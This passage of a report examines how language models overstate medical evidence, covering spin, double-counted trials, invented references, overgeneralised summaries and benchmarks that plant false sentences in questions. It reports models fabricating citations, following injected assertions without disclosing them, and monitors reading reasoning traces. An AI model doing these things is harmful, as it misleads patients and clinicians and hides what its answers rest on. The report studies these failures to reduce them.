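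Some apparent contradictions may be differences of scope. In one of the team's examples of a reversed effect, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Both could be true, because the model described one kind of surgery and the review covered clot removal in general. A patient could still be misled, because the model left out the broader result.

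### Counting one trial several times

Researchers often publish several papers from one trial, for example on the main result, longer follow-up and a subgroup of patients. A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, one of the reviews used in MedEvidence, found five trials reported in 12 records. A model that treated each record as independent evidence would count each trial more than twice, on average.

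This mistake can make an inconclusive result look firm. Suppose a trial finds 15% fewer deaths on a drug, with a plausible range from 30% fewer to 3% more, which is compatible with no benefit. If a model treats two papers from this trial as two trials with the same result and pools them, the range shrinks to between 26% fewer and 3% fewer. The drug then appears to reduce deaths, even though no new patients have been studied.

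The effect on probability is just as large. Under the assumptions used earlier, a treatment's chance of working rises from 10% to 78% after one positive trial and to 99% after a second. A second paper reporting the first trial should leave it close to 78%.

Neither benchmark reports how often models make this mistake. Researchers could measure it with matched pairs, in which a model sees either two papers from one trial or two papers from separate trials with the same results. The model should express more confidence when the trials are separate. It could usually tell the two cases apart by trial registration numbers, though it might have to open the full papers to find them.

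### Favourable wording in abstracts

Researchers sometimes describe their results more favourably than the data justify, which critics call spin. Spin is especially common in abstracts, so it is a particular risk for systems that read only abstracts.

One MedEvidence question shows how a model can be misled. It concerns a trial of methylphenidate, a stimulant, for fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The paper reports that fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug reduces fatigue, and no model gave the right answer, "no difference".

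The reviewers had compared the two groups with each other rather than each with its own starting point. Suppose fatigue fell by 6 points on the drug and 4 on placebo, each with a margin of error of 5 points. Only the first change is significant. But the difference between the groups is only 2 points, with a margin of about 7. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence that the drug had any effect, which a model will miss if it only searches for the word "significant".

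In a larger test, *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 models and found that spin influenced all of them more than it influences people. The models also repeated the spin in summaries they wrote for the public. They could generally recognise spin when asked to look for it, so they failed at least partly because they didn't check. The models tested are now old.

Spin affects some support labels more than others. Even a spun abstract normally names the outcome the study measured, so a model that checks the outcome can still tell a surrogate from the outcome the claim is about. Spin makes it harder to tell "Outcome measured" from "Tested, no benefit", because that depends on reading the result correctly.

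### Invented evidence for absurd treatments

Besides giving too much credit to weak evidence, as in the failures described so far, models can accept apparently strong evidence for something that could hardly be true. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested this with questions about which treatment works better, accompanied by evidence from randomised trials. The researchers replaced the real treatments, in both the questions and the evidence, with four kinds of substitute that ranged from made-up words to toxic substances. The models overwhelmingly accepted the evidence and answered confidently, without warnings, even when the supposed treatment was dangerous.

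This may be the right response to the made-up words. A model that has never heard of a drug has no particular reason to disbelieve a trial of it, and a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would be useless for new medicines. But when the "drug" is a known poison, the model has strong evidence from outside the trial and should conclude that the report is probably mistaken or fabricated.

When a claim is as implausible as homeopathy, even a positive trial leaves it very unlikely, so a sensible reader would look for an error in the trial. GRADE's rules would not prompt a model to do so. Training a model to trust outcome data over mechanisms could make this failure more common if the model learned to accept anything described as a randomised trial.

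A model can reasonably report the results of the supplied studies without endorsing them if someone asks what the studies show, but not if someone asks what to take. In either case, a good answer would state what the supposed trial found and explain why the finding is very hard to believe. It would also keep the support label separate from the probability that the claim is true, since "Outcome measured" only describes what the researchers say they did.

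### Summaries that go further than the study

A model may read a single genuine study correctly and still summarise its findings too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. For example, a summary might change "the drug reduced pain in these patients" to "the drug reduces pain", which no longer limits the finding to the people studied.

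The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people, with a plausible range from 3.06 to 7.70. The ratio of the percentages is smaller than this odds ratio. For example, if 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or 55% of the models' summaries, which is about 2.7 times the human percentage.

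The models differed greatly in how often they overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B were among the worst, doing so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Models may have responded to the request by sounding more authoritative, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

A statement broader than the study it summarises isn't always a mistake. Researchers test a drug on some patients to learn about others, and "beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack" is a fair summary of many large trials. The same wording is much harder to justify after one small trial. Counting generalisations therefore measures how often a model goes beyond its source, but not how often what it says is false.

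These ten models are also out of date, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The problem may also affect newer systems, since Jung and colleagues found that overly general conclusions were one of three common failures in 30 answers they examined from SciConBench. On programmes for children under ten with obesity, the answer from Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro included claims of "clinically meaningful reductions" in body mass index and consistent improvements in diet and activity. The review's conclusion was that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life. But this was a small sample of answers to a different task, and it provides no rate to compare with the earlier one.

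## How fluent explanations stand in for evidence, and what readers conclude

An overstated answer does harm only if somebody believes it. Psychologists found long before language models that people often accept an explanation of how something could happen as evidence that it does happen.

In *The Skills of Argument* (1991), Deanna Kuhn asked people why children fail in school and how they would prove their answer. Many explained how a parent's lack of interest could lead a child to fail. Kuhn called this "pseudoevidence" because it describes how the cause could work without showing that it does. Genuine evidence would compare children whose parents are more and less involved. Brem and Rips (1995), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, report that 66% of Kuhn's college-educated participants gave genuine evidence, compared with 29% of the others. Participants had said they knew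 this topic well, and they did worse on less familiar ones.

Brem and Rips wanted to know whether people lacked the facts or couldn't tell evidence from explanation. They asked 20 people with at least two years of college for evidence on 16 such issues. Half got Kuhn's wording, and the other half could imagine having any information or technique they needed. Genuine evidence made up 29% of all answers in the first group and 42% in the second. The shares rise to 35% and 58% without the answers that were neither evidence nor explanation, such as "I would read the journals", which were far more common in the second group. People therefore knew more about evidence than Kuhn's results suggested, but many still gave explanations even when they could imagine any study they liked.

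Two further experiments asked students to rate how strongly different kinds of support backed an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 7. In one, 24 students saw a single piece of support for each opinion. In the other, 20 students saw eight kinds side by side and were free to compare them:

| Support for the opinion | Seen alone | Seen beside the others |
|---|---|---|
| A general causal story | 4.09 | 3.24 |
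| A field study with random assignment | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Students who saw only the story judged it almost as strong as other students judged the field study when shown it alone. The groups were small and came from one university, but the result matters for chatbots because an assistant usually gives one explanation and nothing to compare it with.

Brem and Rips don't regard relying on stories as simply irrational. People often have to decide before anyone has collected data, and a plausible story can narrow the options. But they risk forgetting which parts of the story were assumptions.

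### The pull of mechanistic detail

An explanation can also persuade people when it adds no information. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues had people judge sound and circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience made the explanations, especially the circular ones, more satisfying to non-experts. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) suggests this may reflect a general preference for reductive explanations, which refer to smaller or more basic parts.

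"It blocks an enzyme that breaks down cartilage" is a reductive explanation of why a supplement might help arthritic knees. Unlike the neuroscience in those experiments, it is relevant, so some increase in confidence is reasonable. But the reader may become more confident for a reason unrelated to how well anyone has tested the supplement. Tešić and Hahn cite several studies in which simply giving people an explanation for something made them more confident that it was true.

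### Arguments written by a model

Language models can produce fluent explanations for almost any claim. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect people's judgement on everyday questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote an argument for this answer (bedrooms are private and quiet) and one against it (many people share theirs), neither of which contained new evidence.

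The team did this for the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average change from ratings that other people had made without any argument, with social situations first:

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
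| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers look better but right answers look worse. When every answer came with a supporting argument, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from almost two points to about one. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean it is only plausible.

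Showing both arguments also lowered the ratings of right answers. If people judge medical claims the same way, an assistant that lists points for and against a well-tested vaccine could make readers doubt it more than the evidence warrants. But the experiment covered only common sense, and people know less about medicine, which could make them easier to sway or more cautious.

The team repeated the test with 17 language models as raters. Supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of both right and wrong answers. Ratings of wrong answers rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice the effect on people. A fluent explanation may therefore raise a model's rating of an unsupported claim, which is a concern for researchers who use models to judge medical answers.

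### Longer explanations, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, but participants couldn't see this number.

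The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The extra length couldn't make the answers more accurate, because the model had chosen each answer before it wrote the explanation. Nor did it help readers spot mistakes, as the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

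Palta and colleagues found almost no link between an argument's length and its effect, but they didn't vary length deliberately. Steyvers and colleagues did, so their result is better evidence that length itself matters. It suggests that when a claim rests only on a mechanism, three more sentences about enzymes could make readers more confident without adding any evidence about whether the treatment works.

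### False context and bare assertions

Models can also be misled by what they read. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. In one example, a made-up threshold presented as official guidance led a model to switch from the right treatment for a melanoma to a wrong one. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models abandoned 51.5% of their originally correct answers.

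The source given for the false sentence made a large difference. Models abandoned 69.5% of their correct answers when the falsehood was attributed to an authority such as a guideline or discharge note, and 65.2% when it had no stated source, but only 18.5% when it was attributed to a patient. Guidelines do deserve more trust than a patient's theory, but the models often gave up correct answers with no evidence that the guideline existed beyond the sentence itself.

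Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed 89 items and judged that in 84.3% of them the original answer was still right after the false sentence was added. In a separate review of 89 model responses, the panel judged that 38.2% were wrong, had incorporated the falsehood and could cause serious harm. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, compared with 62% of all answers.

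The false sentences in MedMisBench at least claimed some medical fact. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of its questions to compare these sentences with bare assertions, which say that an option is correct and give no reason. On part of the set, they also checked whether the model's answer mentioned the misleading sentence:

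| Model | Chose the false option: fabricated evidence | Chose the false option: bare assertion | Didn't mention it: fabricated evidence | Didn't mention it: bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the fabricated evidence. This may be because a model can compare a medical claim with what it learned in training, while "B is correct" offers nothing to check. The models may also have treated the assertion as an answer key, which would be reasonable in an exam but wouldn't apply to a patient's question. When the assertion came from a patient, GPT-5.4 largely ignored it.

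The last two columns matter more for readers. When a model followed a bare assertion, its answer usually didn't mention the assertion and was presented as if it had been worked out from the case. The two open models disclosed the assertion far more often in their reasoning traces, the text they write before answering. A monitoring model that was told what to look for and read an open model's trace caught 78% of the corrupted decisions, with false alarms on 5% of the rest. It caught at most 32% from the final answers alone. The companies behind frontier models don't release full traces, so a doctor using a frontier model would have only the answer to judge from.

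Even a full reasoning trace may not explain a model's answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that the trace helps the model compute its answer but need not describe the computation, even when it reads like a convincing argument. An assistant's account of why it believes a treatment works is therefore poor evidence of what its belief rests on, and readers can't check that account the way they can check a cited trial.

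The wording of a question can also lead a model to give an unsupported mechanism. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested four older models on false medical claims and reports that they denied the claims in 85% of responses when asked whether there was any evidence. All four denied that there is evidence of microchips in vaccines. But when asked how vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and Flan-T5 gave technical-sounding explanations. These models are far behind current assistants, but the example shows why someone who wants to know whether a treatment works shouldn't begin by asking how it works.

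### An audit of five chatbots

In February 2025, a team led by Nicholas Tiller put 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. Two experts in each field rated the answers. *BMJ Open* published the audit, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, in April 2026.

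The experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, if they followed it without professional advice. Open-ended questions accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two questions.

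The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance and stem cells. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, Jeukendrup, one of the researchers, describes nutrition and athletic performance as fields already full of commercial claims and pseudoscience. Many claims in these fields may also have a mechanism but no outcome data. The audit didn't sort claims by their support, so it can't show whether this explains the chatbots' weaker results there.

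The team wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, so the failure rate of one half does not apply to ordinary questions. The chatbots were also more than a year old when the audit appeared. Newer ones did better on a narrower and probably easier subject, an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers: 4 of 11 from Copilot, 4 of 11 from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the answers was potentially harmful.

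### Invented references

In the audit, the chatbots were also asked for scientific references. The median completeness score was 40%, and some of the references didn't exist. According to Jeukendrup, no chatbot gave a complete and accurate list for any question.

A model that answers from memory predicts a reference word by word, like any other text. It can therefore combine author names, a journal and a year that often occur together into a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because readers assume that a cited study exists. A claim supported only by a plausible mechanism can then look as if it has been demonstrated.

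More recent models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested three of them on rosacea, a skin condition. The share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful than giving correct references but better than giving false ones, because the reader can see that the support is missing.

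Readers can easily check that a cited paper exists, but the paper may have measured only a surrogate outcome. A genuine title and journal give them even less reason to suspect a problem.

### Possible causes in training

Part of the cause may be the text that models learn from. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, models seemed more likely to repeat an unsupported medical claim when a larger share of the training documents that discussed it supported it. The share mattered more than the number of supporting documents. This is a correlation in a few older models, but it would explain why a claim that sellers promote and researchers ignore is especially risky, since almost everything written about it is favourable.

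Another proposed cause is that the people who rate answers prefer confident ones. Developers commonly show raters two answers to the same question and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which they will choose. It gives each answer a score *r*, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*ᴮ − *r*ᴬ))

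Suppose two answers differ only in tone, and raters choose the confident one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices must score the confident answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well. Because a confident tone raises the score every time, the assistant may sound confident in far more than 60% of its answers.

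Raters who can't check an answer could plausibly react to long explanations as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did, and would then reward length and assurance. But those participants weren't rating answers for training, and developers can hire experts or give raters rules that penalise overclaiming. HealthBench, for example, awards points for appropriate hedging.

Scoring can also reward guessing. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose the question is which trial showed that a drug prevents strokes, and the model has a 10% chance of naming the right one. A guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Training or selecting models on such scores therefore favours naming a trial, however small the chance of being right, and could encourage invented references. One remedy is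 to penalise confident errors.

These explanations are compatible, and it is unclear how much each contributes to overclaiming about evidence. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model, changing only the raters' instructions or the scoring rule, and compare how often each copy overclaims.

### Wording that helps readers

Guideline and review writers who use GRADE have standard phrases for each level of certainty. Applied to tarvexin, the fictional drug for preventing hip fractures, they look like this:

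| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | Tarvexin reduces hip fractures |
| Moderate | Tarvexin probably reduces hip fractures |
| Low | Tarvexin may reduce hip fractures |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of tarvexin on hip fractures |

Writers describe the size of an effect separately from their certainty about it. In "may slightly reduce", "may" expresses low certainty and "slightly" a small effect. An assistant that shortens this to "can reduce" loses both.

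Steyvers and colleagues tested a similar scale, but with phrases about a model's answer rather than medical evidence. For all three models, readers were most confident after "I am sure", less after "I am somewhat sure" and least after "I am not sure". So people notice graded wording, at least at the start of an answer.

The wording helps only if it matches the model's confidence. To estimate the benefit, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the phrase matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. Readers' confidence was then closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and they had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time. A patient who learns that a claim is doubtful may likewise need to be told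 what to do next, such as asking a pharmacist.

Readers who don't know GRADE's wording convention may not realise that "may" is deliberately weaker than "probably", and people already disagree widely about what "possible" means. GRADE's phrases, like its ratings, also don't show what kind of evidence there is.

An assistant can fix the second problem by adding the support label in plain words: "Tarvexin may reduce hip fractures, but no study has counted them. In the one trial so far, it made hip bones denser." The reader then learns what the researchers measured and what better evidence is missing. Brem and Rips's students judged a causal story more critically when they could see stronger kinds of support beside it, so naming the missing study might have a similar effect. The assistant should also keep any explanation of how the drug works short, or leave it out unless the reader asks.

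Researchers could test this by showing each reader one version of the answer and then asking whether any study has counted fractures in people taking tarvexin. The share who wrongly say yes would correspond to a model's overclaim rate. If that share is higher when the answer includes a paragraph on how the drug strengthens bone, readers are mistaking the explanation for evidence.

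## Improving the labels with prompts and retrieved sources

Clear wording doesn't help if the label is wrong. Developers who can't retrain a model can try to improve its labels by changing the instructions and documents they give it.

### An instruction to check the evidence first

Afrasyab's July 2026 study, in which the two judging models disagreed widely, tested a prompt meant to reduce overconfident medical answers. Under this prompt, a model had to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, judge whether it had enough, and avoid giving a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it didn't. The ordinary prompt included only an instruction to give an accurate and safe answer.

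The items were questions that doctors had asked at work, HealthBench conversations and diagnostic cases, many with details removed. Four models each answered 300 items with both prompts. The new prompt reduced overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, as scored by the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano. The share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 11% to 64%.

The prompt also made models hold back when they had enough information. On 330 diagnostic cases with nothing removed, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The cost varied greatly between models:

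| Model | Overconfident answers, before and after | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3%, then 15.3% | −7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3%, then 27.0% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0%, then 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7%, then 50.7% | −58 points |

These four losses average only 19 points, so Gemini 3.5 Flash must have supplied more than an equal share of the 330 cases. Another model scored the diagnoses, and no clinician has checked its scores.

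The benefit is uncertain too, because the second judge found a reduction only about half as large. Even with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4-nano rated 64% of answers to cases with full information as overconfident, though a firm diagnosis was usually reasonable in those cases. But the prompt did change the models' behaviour. Afrasyab also tested prompts with the same section headings but different instructions, with 480 answers per prompt. The headings alone lowered the share of answers the judge flagged from 46.7% with the ordinary prompt to 37.7%. Adding the instruction to hold back lowered it to 22.9%, while adding an instruction to commit to an answer raised it to 79.8%.

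Afrasyab's prompt dealt mainly with missing facts about a patient. A version for support labels could include the question "Which studies measured this outcome, and in whom?", but this hasn't been tested. Other prompts have made results worse. Several of the strongest models became less accurate on MedEvidence when told to grade studies, and asking models for accurate summaries led to more overgeneralisation. A prompt also can't supply knowledge of a trial that the model never learned about.

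### A procedure for retrieving evidence

A system that can search could label an answer in six steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Search for studies that measured the outcome.
3. Classify the design of each study.
4. Rate each study's risk of bias.
5. Assign the label.
6. Record the search.

The main reason to automate the first step is the number of claims. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's answers to medical questions averaged 19 to 36 claims, depending on the citation format, compared with about 10 in experts' answers. Few readers would check them all. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* adds that existing retrieval methods don't check and correct each claim in a long answer.

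One sentence in Jin and colleagues' data says that four treatments reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covers only two of them. A single verdict on the sentence would be misleading, so the system should split it into four claims, one for each treatment. However, splitting can lose context. If a claim about knee arthritis becomes "it eases arthritis pain", the search may return trials in people with arthritic hands.

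A program can run many searches quickly and repeat them as new trials appear. The search terms should name the population, the treatment and the outcome, because a search for the claim itself tends to find pages that repeat it. A general web search may also favour the wrong sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cited more commercial health publishers, and fewer academic and government sites, than appeared in the top results of an ordinary Google search.

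Guidelines are better starting points, but the system should still open the studies they cite. Jin and colleagues used a small model to check about 57,000 guideline statements against the abstracts of the cited articles, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the article. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32, of which 17 were about whether a treatment works. In one case, a guideline said that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after the operation, but the cited trial found no lasting benefit over those weeks.

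### Whether the source supports the sentence

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Models that search the web usually cite real pages, but those pages often do not support the claim.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program called SourceCheckup to measure this and ran it on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the responses contained something that the cited sources didn't support. That is a strict standard for a long response, so rates for single statements are more informative. Agnoli and colleagues measured those rates for AI Overviews, and *OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured them for three open-weight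 models answering biomedical research questions.

| Source of the figure | What was checked | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Statements by GPT-4o with web search | About 70% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews | About 57% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations to real papers | 37% fully, 47% partly |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-5's citations from memory that matched a real article | 47% to 55%, at least partly |

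Another 20.8% of all statements in the AI Overviews were factual claims with no citation.

Models do better when they have to quote a supplied source, but they often quote too little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and attach an exact quote to every claim. The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotes for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%, mostly because the quotes covered only part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A second search for quotes is worth adding, but the researchers had generated the questions from the guidelines, so a system that searches the open web would probably do worse.

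Models may cite badly partly because they attach citations separately from finding the facts. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss of the internals of a model that retrieves documents. They found that the model's decision to add a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and relevant topics can hide factual failures in research agents' reports.

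Another model can check the citations, but it will make mistakes too. Jin and colleagues found that frontier models, including GPT-5, correctly judged whether an article supported a claim in about 72% to 74% of cases. Their true accuracy may be higher, because some of the benchmark's answers are doubtful. The team's own small model scored about the same, and annotators who reviewed 200 of its answers that had been marked wrong found 127 acceptable.

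Even a perfect citation check wouldn't produce a support label. An experiment on cells in a dish can fully support the sentence "kelmora blocks an enzyme" without showing that the extract helps people's knees.

### Classifying the design

The system can get most of the information it needs for the label by asking the same few questions about each study. Was the treatment assigned at random? What was it compared with? Which outcomes did the researchers measure, and in whom? Models can be good at answering such questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, answered eight fixed questions about weather research articles with 86% to 98% accuracy.

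The question about outcomes matters most. If a model records only that kelmora had a "positive randomised trial", the system could treat a trial that measured a blood marker as evidence about pain. The system should therefore copy the outcome's name and the sentence that reports the result. It should also record the trial's registration number so that it doesn't count two papers on one trial as two trials.

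### Rating the risk of bias

Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, RoB 2, covers five possible sources of bias: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how researchers measured the outcome, and selective reporting. Reviewers answer set questions about each, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of "low", "some concerns" or "high".

Speed is a good reason to automate this step. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial and human reviewers took 31.5. But the model's overall ratings matched Cochrane's only 57.5% of the time on 20 trials and 70% on another 20, for which the reviews had asked a slightly different question. Cochrane had rated 12 of the first 20 "some concerns" and all of the second 20 "high", so always answering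 "some concerns" for the first set and "high" for the second would have matched 60% and 100% of its ratings.

Studies published in 2026 tested models that are now old and had mixed results. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings with published RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials and found kappas of 0.06 to 0.13, barely better than chance. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026), o3-mini-high agreed with Cochrane on 79% and 86% of overall ratings in two runs on 29 trials, but the study counted "some concerns" and "high" as the same rating. On the five individual sources of bias, the model averaged 74.5%, while always answering "low" would have scored 78.6%.

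Human reviewers also disagree with one another. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-o3 matched the original reviewers' overall ratings on 36% of 50 trials, but a new human panel matched them on only 54%. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a kappa of just 0.16 between experienced reviewers using RoB 2. A model that disagrees with a published rating may therefore be right, but it is hard to show that any model's ratings are reliable if experts can't agree on the answers.

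Some errors come from misread or missing information. In Huang and colleagues' test, the model misread how many people had entered or finished a trial, calculated the wrong share of missing data, and then got later questions wrong. The models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested couldn't retrieve public trial protocols even after finding the right registration numbers. Better extraction won't fix every error, though, because in about three-quarters of the disagreements between model and reviewers in Lai and colleagues' study, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently.

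Letting an ordinary program apply the tool's rules helps. Huang and colleagues' model answered 83.2% of the detailed questions correctly. When the researchers calculated the ratings from those answers, agreement on the second set of 20 trials rose from 70% to 90%.

Human checking also improves accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained a model to rate risk of bias and give a supporting quote, using passages that a clinician had chosen. The model got about 74% of 161 ratings right. When two clinicians each checked its ratings, accuracy rose to 82.0% for one and 84.5% for the other, and neither changed a right rating to a wrong one. The team didn't test clinicians working without the model, so we can't tell whether the model improved their ratings.

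### Assigning the label and recording the search

Once the system has recorded the population, comparison, outcome and result, an ordinary program can apply most of the rules for choosing a label. It will give identical records the same label, and anyone can inspect the rules. The program can't decide whether a 70-year-old is too different from the people in a trial, or what the smallest worthwhile benefit would be. A person should settle those questions in advance where possible.

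The risk-of-bias rating should go in the note beside the label, so that an error in the rating can't cause a surrogate to be labeled "outcome measured." That label depends on what researchers measured. If nobody has checked the rating, the note can include that.

The system should also save its search terms, the databases it used, the date, and whether it read full papers or only abstracts. A program should copy these details from the search log, because a model asked to describe its search from memory could make them up.

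### How errors compound

Suppose the search, the design classification, the risk-of-bias rating and the choice of label are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

About a third of claims would therefore contain an error. If the risk-of-bias rating is right only 60% of the time and the other steps stay at 90%, the chance of getting a whole claim right falls to 44%. With every step at 90%, the chance of getting all seven claims in the kelmora answer right is about 5%. To be right about a single claim 90% of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 97.4% of the time.

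Errors are probably not independent, since an obscure or badly reported trial can cause mistakes at every step. With a 10% error rate at each of the four steps, 90% of claims would come out right if the same claims failed every time, but only 60% would if no claim failed more than once. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that citation errors cluster. Sources failed to support about 30% of GPT-4o's statements, but slightly more than half of its responses were fully supported. If errors were independent, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time.

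Checks between steps can recover much of the lost accuracy. If a person catches half the errors at each step, each step is right 95% of the time instead of 90%, and all four are right 81% of the time. Leaving the risk-of-bias rating out of the label also helps, because the label then depends on only three steps. Even without checks, it would be right about 73% of the time.

### When the label should read "Support unknown"

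The label should be "Support unknown" when:

- the assistant didn't search, or the search failed
- it found a study that may have measured the outcome but couldn't read enough of it to check
- repeated runs give different labels and nobody has settled which is right.

A completed search that finds no study of the outcome isn't on this list, because another label, such as "Mechanism tested", will then fit.

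Developers can set a threshold for how likely a label must be to be right before the assistant gives it instead of "Support unknown". Suppose a wrong label does four times as much harm as an unnecessary "Support unknown". If a label has probability *p* of being right, its expected harm is 4(1 − *p*), compared with 1 for "Support unknown", so the assistant should give the label only if *p* is above 75%. In the example above, a label that depends on three unchecked steps would just miss this threshold, but one with human checks would pass. Developers could set a higher threshold for "Outcome measured", because wrongly giving that label overstates the evidence.

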